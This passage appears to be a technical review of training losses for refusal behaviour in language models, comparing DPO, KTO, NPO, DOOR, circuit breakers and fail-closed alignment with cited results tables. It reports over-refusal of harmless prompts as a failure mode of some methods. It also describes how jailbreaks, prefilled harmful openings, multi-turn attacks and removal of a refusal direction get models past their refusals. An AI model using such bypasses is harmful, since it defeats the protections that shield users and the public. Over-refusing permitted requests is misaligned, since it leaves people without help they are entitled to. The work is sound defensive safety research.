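With β at 0.1, the model is almost certain to begin with the refusal well before the weight has faded. With β at 0.5, the weight has dropped to a tenth of its initial value while more than a quarter of replies would still begin another way. The refusal's probability can't fall in this setting, because raising its score and lowering a competitor's always makes the refusal more likely. Such a fall, called likelihood displacement, can happen only when several responses share parameters.

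The length of real replies, which the single-choice derivation leaves out, is a stronger reason for concern. If each of 200 harmful tokens becomes 10% less likely, the margin reaches 20 and the weight drops to a quarter of its initial value, even though "Sure" is still the most likely opening. Under-training is then a real possibility, even with β at 0.1. It depends on how much of the change falls on the opening rather than the later tokens, and earlier sections give some reason to expect large changes at the opening.

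Zhao and colleagues also argue that DPO does not lower the scores of responses that appear in neither half of the pair. Cross-entropy on the refusal lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to its probability. In the DPO gradient, this part of the refusal's term cancels against the same part of the harmful answer's term, so only the harmful answer's score goes down. For example, if the harmful answer begins with "Sure", cross-entropy lowers the first-token scores of "Here" and "Step" as well, but DPO lowers only the score of "Sure". The cancellation holds only while the two responses share the same preceding text, which for most pairs means just the first token. The argument still matters because the opening largely determines whether the model refuses.

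From this, Zhao and colleagues reason that training on a pair might also raise the score of some response outside the data, which would make the refusal less likely. That would happen if the response's gradient aligned with the refusal's and opposed the harmful answer's. The DPO formula doesn't imply that it does, and they present it only as a possibility. Their argument is also limited to new responses to requests in the training data. They discuss the practically unlimited range of attacks, but how a refusal spreads to a new request depends on the similarity that the kernel K measures between requests, which the DPO loss alone doesn't determine. As a remedy, they propose a combined loss called DOOR, which keeps the weight on the refusal constant.

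The fading weight also limits how much a developer gains by boosting refusal examples. Multiplying a pair's loss by k changes its weight to k × σ(−βm). Once the margin m is large, this is about the same as the unboosted weight at a margin smaller by (ln k) ÷ β. Multiplying by 5 therefore extends the push by about 16 units of margin when β is 0.1, and by about 3 when β is 0.5. The multiplier also strengthens the push against the harmful answer and the push towards the refusal by the same factor. If most of the margin comes from making the harmful answer less likely, a larger weight on the pair may do little to make the refusal more likely.

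### How other preference losses change the weight

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the margin a target:

L = (m − 1 ÷ (2κ))²

The weight on the difference between the two gradients is now 2 × (target − m). If κ is 0.1, the target is 5, and the weight falls in a straight line from 10 at a margin of 0 to 0 at a margin of 5. At larger margins the weight is negative, so training pushes the refusal's probability down and the harmful answer's up. IPO therefore stops pushing the pair apart at a margin of 5, where DPO with β at 0.1 still has three quarters of its initial weight. But like DPO, IPO depends only on the margin, so log-probability changes of −5 for the refusal and −10 for the harmful answer give the same loss as changes of +5 and 0.

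Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each response has a label, good or bad, and the loss on it is

good: λ_D × [1 − σ(β × (change − z₀))]

bad: λ_U × [1 − σ(β × (z₀ − change))]

Here z₀ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model, which the program recalculates for each batch. Because KTO judges every response separately, a fall in the harmful answer's probability can't fully compensate for a fall in the refusal's. With β at 0.1, z₀ at 0 and both multipliers at 1, the total loss is 0.62 when the log-probability changes by 0 for the refusal and −20 for the harmful answer, and 0.70 when the changes are −5 and −25, whereas DPO gives the same loss in both cases.

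KTO's weight, however, is proportional to σ(s) × (1 − σ(s)), where s is the number inside σ. The weight is largest when s is 0 and shrinks as s moves away from 0 in either direction. With the same settings, this product is 0.25 for a refusal whose log-probability hasn't changed and 0.10 for one whose log-probability has risen or fallen by 20. A refusal that has become very unlikely therefore gets less weight, although it would seem to need more.

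The multipliers λ_D and λ_U let a developer weight desirable and undesirable examples separately. The desirable examples normally include both helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones, so raising λ_D strengthens both. Raising λ_U penalizes harmful answers more strongly. Neither multiplier applies to refusals alone, so a developer who wanted to boost only refusals would need another multiplier that depends on the request.

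ORPO combines cross-entropy on the refusal with a comparison of odds:

L = −log p(y⁺ | x) − λ × log σ(log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻))

The odds of a response are p ÷ (1 − p). When the refusal has much higher odds than the harmful answer, ORPO's comparison term fades but its SFT term continues at full strength, so the model keeps training on the refusal however large the gap grows. But without a reference model, the comparison depends on the current gap, not the change since training began. If the program uses the probabilities of whole responses, length alone can create a huge gap. With an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 20-token refusal totals −20 and a 400-token harmful answer totals −400. The comparison would then contribute nothing from the first step, and ORPO would be plain SFT. Averaging over tokens before comparing the responses avoids this.

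SafeDPO uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. It swaps the two responses in a pair if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. For a safe response preferred to an unsafe one, the loss is

L = −log σ(βm − C)

and the weight becomes σ(C − βm). With β at 0.1 and a margin of 20, raising C from 0 to 2 raises the weight from 0.12 back to 0.5. In general, C postpones the fading by C ÷ β units of margin.

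Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, show that subtracting a penalty of C from the reward for every unsafe response gives the same loss. They note that the safety term changes how much a pair counts but not the direction of the update. SafeDPO therefore has no protection against likelihood displacement, and could make it worse by pushing for longer. They also derive a family of alternative losses and recommend one whose weight keeps growing as the model favours the harmful answer more strongly, whereas DPO's weight levels off at 1. According to their formula, the weight also grows again when the model already strongly favours the safe answer. This would prevent updates from stopping too early, but they might then continue for too long, since nothing in the loss itself would ever stop them.

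### An early comparison on Falcon

One of the first broad comparisons of these losses for safety was a 2024 experiment on Falcon 11B, an open model from Abu Dhabi. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, trained the instruction-tuned version on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with a safer and a less safe response to each prompt. They tested the results on about 14,000 plain and 31,000 adversarial prompts, with a safety classifier as the judge. These are the figures for five of the models (in %):

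| Training | Safe responses, plain prompts | ASR, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 64.4 | 45.6 |
| ORPO | 66.4 | 33.1 |
| KTO | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 99.3 | 1.0 |
| IPO | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The experiment did not test for over-refusal, so a model that refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and the near-perfect scores are weak support for the claim in the title. ORPO's poor result is more informative, because even learning to refuse indiscriminately would have raised its score. ORPO may have done poorly because the preferred response in a pair was sometimes still harmful, just less so than the other. Its cross-entropy term would then teach the model to reproduce that response, while the other losses would only widen the gap between the two. The experiment can't confirm this, and ORPO's λ may instead have been unsuitable.

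### KTO and DPO on Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce toxic output in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They started from SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, and used 25,000 training examples, half of them with unsafe prompts. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts, and the model's own earlier replies served as the bad responses. The safe prompts had only one response each, so KTO could use them but DPO could not.

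The table shows results on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts from the same source, and on TOXIGEN, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups (all in %):

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Toxic replies, TOXIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 0.2 | 50.5 | 19.5 |
| SFT | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| KTO | 76.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
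| DPO | 92.7 | 69.4 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4 | 24.0 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3 | 30.6 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

SFT alone was better at teaching the model to refuse than either preference loss alone. This fits the idea that training with a preference loss can mainly make the bad response less likely. KTO's lower rate of toxic replies doesn't clearly contradict this, because the toxicity classifier also flagged some refusals. After SFT, the model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts, but the classifier flagged 9.8% of its replies as toxic, so at least 8.3% of replies must have been flagged refusals. Perhaps those refusals repeated the offensive words.

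The DPO model refused 69.4% of safe prompts mainly because every example it trained on ended in a refusal. When Lim and colleagues restricted KTO in the same way, its refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.0% to 30.6%. They see learning from unpaired examples as KTO's main advantage, and in their setting it was. But DPO could also have used the safe prompts if each had been paired with a refusal as the rejected response.

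KTO on its own was unstable. The rewards oscillated during training, and at one point z₀ rose sharply while the rewards on unsafe examples declined. Lim and colleagues suspect that the jump made the model learn mostly from good examples and little from bad ones. The formula for the weight makes this plausible. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 0, a good response whose log-probability has risen by 20 and a bad one whose log-probability has fallen by 20 both have a weight of 0.10. If z₀ jumps to 40, the good response still has a weight of 0.10, but the bad one's drops to 0.0025. Running SFT before KTO avoided the jump.

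They also propose a modified loss, KTO-S, which reverses the sign of z₀ for responses that have become more likely than they were in the reference model. In the example above, the good response's weight would also drop to 0.0025, so the two weights would be balanced again. Training curves were smoother with KTO-S, but the finished models were no better. They refused unsafe prompts at almost the same rate as models trained with ordinary KTO, and models trained with KTO-S after SFT refused 4.1% of safe prompts, compared with 1.0% for ordinary KTO.

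### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa think the gradient matters more than the optimum that a loss would reach in theory, since training rarely gets there. They therefore designed Suan, a preference loss published in September 2026, by choosing its gradient first. Its preference term has the gradient

−σ(−gap − τ) × [∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x)]

where the gap is log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) and τ is a positive setting. The bracket is the same as in DPO, but the weight depends on how the model ranks the two responses now instead of how much the ranking has changed. DPO starts every pair at 0.5, including those where the reference model already strongly prefers the refusal. With τ at 1, Suan gives a weight of 0.98 to a pair with a gap of −5, 0.27 to a pair with no gap and 0.002 to a pair with a gap of 5. As with ORPO, a short refusal paired with a long harmful answer would count as settled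 from the beginning if the program uses whole-response probabilities.

A regularisation term pulls both responses back towards their original probabilities. For each of them, the gradient is

(σ(change) − ½) × ∇log p(y | x)

If the refusal has become less likely, the bracket is negative and training pushes the refusal's likelihood back up, so this term directly penalises likelihood displacement. Its size is at most a half before Suan multiplies it by a setting also called β, which works differently from DPO's β. With β at 0.1, the pull is at most 0.05. The preference term falls below that level once the gap passes about 2, where the refusal is about seven times as likely as the harmful answer. Beyond that point, the regularisation can keep the two likelihoods where they are.

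Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO on the base versions of eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo families. Each model first went through SFT on Alpaca and then through one pass over about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples. Averaging their figures over the eight models gives:

| Training | HarmBench ASR (%) | SORRY-Bench ASR (%) | XSTest refused (%) | OR-Bench refused (%) | AlpacaEval (1–5) |
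|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6 | 39.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 4.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.37 |

DPO taught these models to refuse direct harmful requests, which is evidence against a general claim that it under-trains refusals, but it also made them over-refuse. With Suan, the models refused far fewer harmless prompts and their answers stayed helpful, but harmful requests succeeded more than twice as often as with DPO. DPO had the lower attack success rate (ASR) for all eight models on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Suan's compromise is better for many uses, but the abstract's claim of superior safety alignment doesn't hold if safety is measured by ASR alone.

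The comparison also favours Suan somewhat. The other three losses ran with the default settings from the papers that introduced them, while Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's τ based on its results for Llama-3.1 on AlpacaEval, XSTest and a set of malicious instructions, all of which are also among the final tests. Tuning could matter a lot. IPO was the safest loss on plain prompts in the Falcon experiment, but here it lost most of the safety gain, with a HarmBench ASR ranging from 9.9% for Llama to 34.9% for OLMo. IPO stops at a target margin that the developer sets, so a different target might have given quite different results. The comparison did not include adaptive jailbreaks, which are the main concern of Zhao and colleagues.

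Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β for three of the losses on Llama-3.1. At 0.01, the quality of DPO's output collapsed, which made its ASR meaningless. A likely reason is that with β that small, the weight is still 0.45 at a margin of 20 and 0.27 at a margin of 100, so DPO keeps pushing the pair apart long after the margin is large. Earlier work that they cite found that DPO did best with β around 0.1 and worse both near 0.01 and from 1 upwards. When β is large, the weight shrinks while the margin is still small, so DPO stops pushing too early.

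Raising β kept Suan closer to the reference model at every step of the sweep, but didn't reliably do so for DPO or SafeDPO. This makes Suan's β easier to use. Suan was also more helpful and less prone to over-refusal than the other two throughout the sweep. However, the reference was the SFT model, which complied with about 40% of HarmBench's requests, so a large enough β would bring that behaviour back.

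### Pairs that also show when not to refuse

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, offer another account of DPO's limits. They show that the lowest value a preference loss can reach is related to a divergence between the distributions of good and bad responses. This is the total variation distance for KTO and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for binary classifier optimisation (BCO), a related loss that also uses good and bad labels. DPO corresponds to no familiar divergence, so they simulated its behaviour on pairs of bell curves moved steadily apart. DPO's measure levelled off first, which they take to mean that it is insensitive to differences between distributions that are already far apart.

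This is the fading weight in another form, since log σ of a large difference is close to zero and hardly changes as the difference grows. It seems less convincing as an explanation of why KTO or BCO should do better, because refusals and harmful answers hardly overlap as texts. When two distributions don't overlap at all, the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are both at their maximum, so further separation doesn't change them either.

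They trained five models with DPO, KTO, BCO and a new loss, KLDO, built on the KL divergence. ASR on AdvBench was as follows (in %):

| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-2-7B (after SFT) | 21.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7 | 40.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

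DPO did worst on four of the five models, and BCO beat KTO on all of them. The gradients provide a simpler explanation for both results. BCO and KLDO have separate terms for good responses, so they keep pushing up the refusal's probability even when the harmful answer's probability drops. BCO's weight on a refusal also keeps rising as the refusal becomes less likely, while KTO's rises and then falls. Directly raising the probability of good responses may have helped especially because most of these models had no prior instruction tuning. The 87.7% for Mistral still looks more like a failed run than a typical result. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, which began with SFT, DPO brought a different Mistral model down to 9.6% on AdvBench.

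For refusal training, the most useful part of Haldar and colleagues' work is probably their comparison of two kinds of data. In ordinary preference data, the chosen response to a harmful request is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer, but both responses to a harmless request are helpful, and the better one is chosen. In what they call compliance-refusal data, harmless requests also pair an answer with a refusal. The chosen response is a helpful answer, and the rejected one is "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request."

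They trained Llama-3.2-1B on both versions, with the same prompts. ASR on AdvBench fell with every loss (in %):

| Loss | Preference data | Compliance-refusal data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| KTO | 32.1 | 13.3 |
| BCO | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| KLDO | 22.1 | 10.8 |

The toy model of the previous section suggests why a model gets better at refusing harmful requests when the only new information concerns harmless ones. It had a term b that raised the probability of refusing every request and a term u that raised it only for harmful ones. With ordinary preference data, a model can fit the harmful pairs partly by raising b, and the harmless pairs hardly counteract this because neither of their responses is a refusal. With compliance-refusal data, the harmless pairs lower b again, so the model has to rely on u, which means recognising harm. Haldar and colleagues prove a related result, that compliance-refusal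 data separates safe from harmful prompts at least as well as preference data does. The proof covers KTO, BCO and KLDO, but for DPO they only conjecture that the proof's main condition holds.

This explanation also predicts less over-refusal, but the comparison of the two datasets reports only ASR and the distance between the model's internal vectors for safe and harmful prompts. It covers one small model and a benchmark of direct commands. A simple next step would be to measure how often models refuse harmless prompts after DPO on each kind of data. The Singlish results suggest that the difference could be large.

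## Penalising harmful responses as well as rewarding refusals

DPO pushes up the log-probability of a refusal and pushes down that of a harmful answer, using the same weight for both, which shrinks during training. A developer can instead give the harmful answer a separate loss and set the strength of that loss independently. It is hard to know when to stop penalising the harmful answer, because its log-probability can fall without limit.

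### Why gradient ascent damages a model

The simplest penalty reverses supervised fine-tuning. For a harmful answer h to a request x, training minimises

L = log p(h | x)

This is cross-entropy with its sign changed, and researchers call it gradient ascent because training on it increases the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, since no probability exceeds 1, but the reversed loss falls towards minus infinity as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero.

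The gradient doesn't shrink either. The push on a target token's score has size 1 − p under both losses. Cross-entropy raises the score, so its push shrinks as training succeeds, but gradient ascent lowers the score, so its push grows. In the filing-cabinet example, "Sure" had a probability of 0.60, so the first push under gradient ascent is 0.40. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the push is 0.99.

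Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that gradient ascent can move a simple classifier away from its starting point at a constant speed. They also tested it on a language model using TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, some of which the model must forget. The model's usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish. Forgetting improved only briefly before it got worse. They call this catastrophic collapse. The damage spreads because the same parameters produce all of a model's text, and most words in a harmful answer are ordinary words that the model needs elsewhere.

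Gradient ascent also doesn't determine what the model should produce instead. In the example, "I" had a probability of 0.05, and all tokens other than "I" and "Sure" had a combined probability of 0.35. If training eliminated "Sure" and the others kept their proportions, "I" would rise only to 0.125. The remaining 0.875 would go to other openings, some of which could also begin a harmful answer.

### Negative preference optimisation

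Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is DPO without the chosen response. Its loss is

L = −(2 ÷ β) × log σ(−β × change(h)) = (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the harmful answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Since r^β is never negative, the loss can't fall below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this lower bound. The gradient shows more directly why training slows down:

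∇L = [2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)] × ∇log p(h | x)

For gradient ascent, the weight in the square brackets would always be 1. NPO's weight also starts at 1, but with β at 0.1 it drops to 0.24 once the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 20, and to 0.04 once it has fallen by 40. As β approaches zero, the weight stays closer to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

NPO never quite stops lowering the probability of the harmful answer, because its loss reaches its minimum only when that probability is zero. Suppose that each step lowers the log-probability in proportion to the weight, and that each method has trained long enough to lower it by 20. With ten times as many steps, the total fall would be about 44 under NPO and 200 under gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and they suspect that some drift is unavoidable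 in any method that undoes earlier training.

Unlike DPO's weight, NPO's doesn't depend on how likely the refusal is, so making the refusal more likely can't remove the penalty on the harmful response. But NPO is still sensitive to length, as DPO is, so the penalty on a long answer can fade while the answer's opening is still quite likely.

On TOFU, versions of NPO were the first methods to forget half or more of the authors with reasonable results, whereas earlier methods worked poorly for a tenth. The best versions added cross-entropy on the data to be kept. This is good evidence that NPO is more stable, but forgetting differs from refusing. A model scores well on TOFU if it behaves as if it had never seen the biographies, and such a model might well invent one. A safe model has to recognise a harmful request and decline it, which NPO alone doesn't teach.

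### Two penalties without refusal examples

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, whose over-refusal results came up earlier, nevertheless made models much safer without refusal examples. They started from the base versions of Llama 7B, Llama 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To obtain harmful answers, they first trained each model on Alpaca, which left it willing to answer almost anything, and kept 1,000 of its replies that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. They then trained the base model afresh on 20,000 Alpaca examples and these 1,000 harmful answers, with the loss

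L = cross-entropy on ordinary answers + λ × penalty on harmful answers

One of their penalties acts on likelihood:

penalty = −log(1 − p(h | x))

The penalty comes from ORPO, with the odds of the missing chosen response fixed at 1. It has the same form as HarmBench's "away" loss and likewise weakens as the harmful response becomes less probable. It multiplies ∇log p(h | x) by p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. If p were the probability of the whole response, the penalty would be close to zero from the start, because a 200-token answer is extremely improbable even if each token is fairly likely. The program presumably uses a per-token average instead.

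The likelihood penalty doesn't distinguish between replacements. If the model stops beginning with "Sure" and begins with "Certainly", the penalty on that token is gone, although the harmful answer may continue as before. The other penalty therefore uses the Earth Mover Distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another when moving probability between two tokens costs more the less similar they are. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham measure similarity with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, after scaling each to length 1. At each position of the harmful answer, the penalty is

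penalty = −‖e(hₜ) − Σᵥ p(v) × e(v)‖²

Here e(hₜ) is the embedding of the harmful answer's next token, and the sum is the average embedding of the tokens the model predicts. Training increases the distance between the two. Suppose "Sure" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "Certainly" and 0.1 with "I" (invented numbers). If the model moves all its probability from "Sure" to "Certainly", the squared distance rises from 0 to 0.4. If it moves all of it to "I", the distance rises to 1.8. Training therefore also lowers the probability of openings similar to the harmful one. The squared distance can't exceed 4, so this penalty is bounded, unlike the one in gradient ascent.

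The formula is a lower bound on the Earth Mover Distance, up to a constant. The published proof gives a constant of 1 ÷ (2|V|²), where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This is so small that the bound is almost uninformative, but Jensen's inequality gives the same bound with a constant of ½, so the method has a stronger justification than the published proof provides. The exact Earth Mover Distance would also be easy to compute here, because the data contain a single next token at each position. It is the average distance from the predicted tokens to that token, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

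### How few harmful answers are enough

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham report that the Earth Mover penalty works with harmful answers amounting to about 0.5% of the ordinary data. That figure belongs to their smallest setting, with 100 harmful answers. The main runs used 1,000, or 5%. For comparison, they trained other models on the same data with refusals in place of the harmful answers, following the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues. They tested all the models on the 518 direct harmful requests from that earlier work, which were not part of the training data. Adding up their counts over the four test sets gives the following numbers of harmful responses:

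| Model | Likelihood penalty, 1,000 examples | Likelihood penalty, 100 | Earth Mover penalty, 1,000 | Earth Mover penalty, 100 | Refusals, 1,000 | Refusals, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 80 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 74 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 62 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 88 |

With 1,000 examples, all three methods worked and the differences between them were mostly small. With 100, only the Earth Mover penalty kept harmful responses rare. Most of the other two methods' failures came from one test set of hateful instructions.

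Lu, Sinha and Varakantham tuned the penalty weight λ separately for each number of harmful answers. When that number fell from 1,000 to 100, λ rose from 0.83 to 9 for the Earth Mover penalty on Llama 7B. For the likelihood penalty, it rose from 5.5 to 55 on Llama 13B and from 2.4 to 25 on Mistral. The total weight on harmful answers therefore stayed roughly constant while their variety fell to a tenth. The heavier weighting did not make up for the lost variety under the likelihood penalty, but it nearly did under the Earth Mover penalty, perhaps because each example also penalises tokens with similar meanings.

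The refusal examples in the last two columns seem to have had no such multiplier, since the method of Bianchi and colleagues just mixes them into the training data. Cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 therefore cut both their variety and their total weight to a tenth. Because both changed, the gap between 5 and 80 harmful responses for Llama 7B doesn't show that penalising harmful answers uses data better than rewarding refusals. A fair test would have given each of the 100 refusals ten times the weight.

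A further test casts doubt on whether 100 harmful answers are enough, although 100 looked nearly as good as 1,000 on direct requests. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham report attack success rates against their method without describing the attack. The attack succeeded 19.6% of the time with 1,000 harmful answers, 34.8% with 300 and 63.0% with 100. The rate was 60.0% for a model trained on 1,000 refusals and 69.6% for one trained on 100. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have used only about 46 requests, but the drop in protection with fewer harmful answers is too large to dismiss.

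### The comparison with KTO and the effect on answers

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham also trained models with KTO, labelling the harmful answers as bad and the Alpaca answers as good. KTO did not make any of the four models comparably safe. It also produced worse answers on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The average preference rate over the four models was 53.2% with KTO, compared with 65.0% for ordinary SFT, 63.7% with the likelihood penalty and 66.0% with the Earth Mover penalty. On multiple-choice questions, most of the differences were small.

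They blame KTO's poor answers on its reference model. KTO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference, and here the reference was a base model that had never learned to follow instructions, so this was easy to achieve. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed the loss on ordinary answers as well as the penalty on harmful ones, because both of their own penalties kept full cross-entropy on the ordinary answers and KTO replaced it. In the Singlish experiment, KTO was run on a model that already followed instructions, with refusals as good responses, and the model learned to refuse most unsafe prompts.

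The results support the claim that the two penalties leave ordinary answers largely intact. The Earth Mover penalty's one-point advantage over SFT is too small to count as an improvement, though it appeared in all four models. The safety results could overstate how much safer the models became, because the moderation tool that selected the harmful answers for training was also one of the judges.

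### DOOR

The loss that Zhao and colleagues propose as a remedy for DPO's weaknesses, called Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), uses both halves of a preference pair but gives each its own term. With a refusal r and a harmful answer h, it is

L = −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) + NPO loss on h

The first term is cross-entropy on a refusal that follows a harmful beginning, as in the augmented examples of Qi and colleagues, and it trains the model to break off a harmful answer it has begun. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, which makes the model less likely to begin one. A variant, W-DOOR, also gives individual refusal tokens different weights.

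DOOR solves the problem of the shared weight by separating the terms. In DPO, a large fall in the harmful answer's log-probability weakens the push towards the refusal, even if the refusal has become no more likely. In DOOR, the same fall weakens only the penalty, and cross-entropy keeps raising the refusal's probability at full weight until the refusal is likely. A developer using DOOR can also give refusal examples more weight without penalising harmful answers more heavily, which isn't possible in DPO because both share one weight.

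Zhao and colleagues presented DOOR in 2025 with these results for Llama-3-8B. The multi-turn attack spreads a harmful request over several messages:

| Training | ASR with a harmful opening supplied (%) | ASR, multi-turn attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.1 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 |

How to interpret the first column depends on which models were trained with harmful beginnings. The SFT model almost certainly was, because its 7.1% is close to what Lyu and colleagues measured after training with harmful beginnings and far below what they measured after training on plain refusals. If so, SFT here is DOOR without the NPO term, the penalty on harmful answers accounts for only 1.6 points, and most of the protection comes from the data.

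DPO's figure is harder to interpret. The 14-point gap between DPO and SFT is evidence against DPO's loss only if its pairs also included refusals after harmful openings. If they did not, the DPO model was not trained to recover from such openings, and the gap could come largely from the data.

The three losses give nearly the same results in the multi-turn column. Reliably distinguishing 48.9% from 51.1% would take about 4,000 independent conversations per model. It isn't surprising that all three models complied about half the time, since neither term of DOOR trains the model on anything that resembles a request spread over several messages.

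### Rerouting internal activations

The losses so far all act on the probabilities of tokens. Zhao and colleagues also report that resistance to jailbreaks correlates with how a model represents refusal and harmful tokens internally, which suggests applying a loss to those representations directly. Representation rerouting, the method behind so-called circuit breakers, does this. It compares the internal vectors, or activations, of the model in training with those of a frozen copy:

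L = c₁ × max(0, cos(a, a₀)) on harmful text + c₂ × ‖a − a₀‖ on ordinary text

Here a is the activation in the model being trained, a₀ is the activation in the frozen copy on the same text, and c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the two terms. The activations are identical at the start, so their cosine on a harmful answer is 1. Training turns a away from a₀ until they are at right angles. The cosine is then 0 and the first term has no further effect, so, like the Earth Mover penalty, it can't keep decreasing without limit. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

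*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes rerouting as steering harmful internal states towards nonsensical completions, so the method doesn't specify that the model should refuse. A judge that looks for harmful content will count nonsense as safe, although a clear refusal would serve the user better.

On the same multi-turn test, the rerouted model had an ASR of 21.3%, less than half that of DOOR. This may be because rerouting depends less on the form of the request. No matter how an attacker spreads a request over a conversation, the model eventually has to write the harmful content, and rerouting disrupts the activations that accompany it. But part of the gap may again come from the training data rather than the loss, because rerouting has its own published training set, which includes 5,000 harmful prompts on a wide range of topics.

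### Training refusals while suppressing the existing ones

Coalson and Hong also work on activations, but they return to cross-entropy on refusals and have no penalty on harmful answers. They start from the finding that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in activation space. A simple way to estimate it is to subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, then

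a − (a · r) × r

is the activation with the refusal direction removed. Removing the direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The six jailbreaks they examined all weakened the direction, by up to 83%.

Fail-closed alignment trains the model to refuse even when the directions it relies on for refusal are removed. In each round, a search finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. On harmful training prompts, the method removes this direction and all those found earlier, at every layer and token, while minimising the cross-entropy of a refusal. On harmless prompts, it removes nothing and uses KL divergence to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's. The main experiments ran ten rounds.

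Training with the refusal direction removed should work better than more of the same refusal training, and the gradient of cross-entropy helps explain why. If a model already gives "I" a probability of 0.95, another refusal example produces a gradient of only 0.05 on that token's logit. Removing the refusal direction might lower the probability to 0.05, and the same example then produces a gradient of 0.95. Because the model can't use the old direction, the update has to develop another way of producing the refusal. Giving refusal examples more weight would only multiply the small gradient, and would mostly strengthen the mechanism that jailbreaks can already weaken.

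Coalson and Hong tested five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six jailbreaks, and optimised three of the attacks afresh against every trained model. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Training | ASR (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) | Conversation score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 28.4 | 92.4 | 6.6 |
| Refusals after harmful beginnings | 11.1 | 58.8 | 4.9 |
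| Adversarial training on input embeddings | 4.5 | 46.4 | 5.6 |
| Removal of one refusal direction at random places | 3.3 | 59.6 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial training on activations | 2.1 | 61.2 | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 79.6 | 6.3 |

The lead over adversarial training on activations is 0.44 points, just short of statistical significance. That method disturbs the model's internal vectors to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. Training on refusals after harmful beginnings averaged 11.1%, largely because it left ASR at 39.6% on Gemma2-9B, close to the original 47.5%. Without that model, its average would be 4.0%. Fail-closed alignment was also vulnerable on Gemma2-9B to an attack that reverses the order of the words, which succeeded 21.5% of the time.

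The advantage on XSTest is less certain because Coalson and Hong trained their own models on 200 of the benchmark's 250 safe prompts and tested them on the other 50, which are very similar. For the other methods, they used published models where these existed, and didn't control what data those had been trained on.

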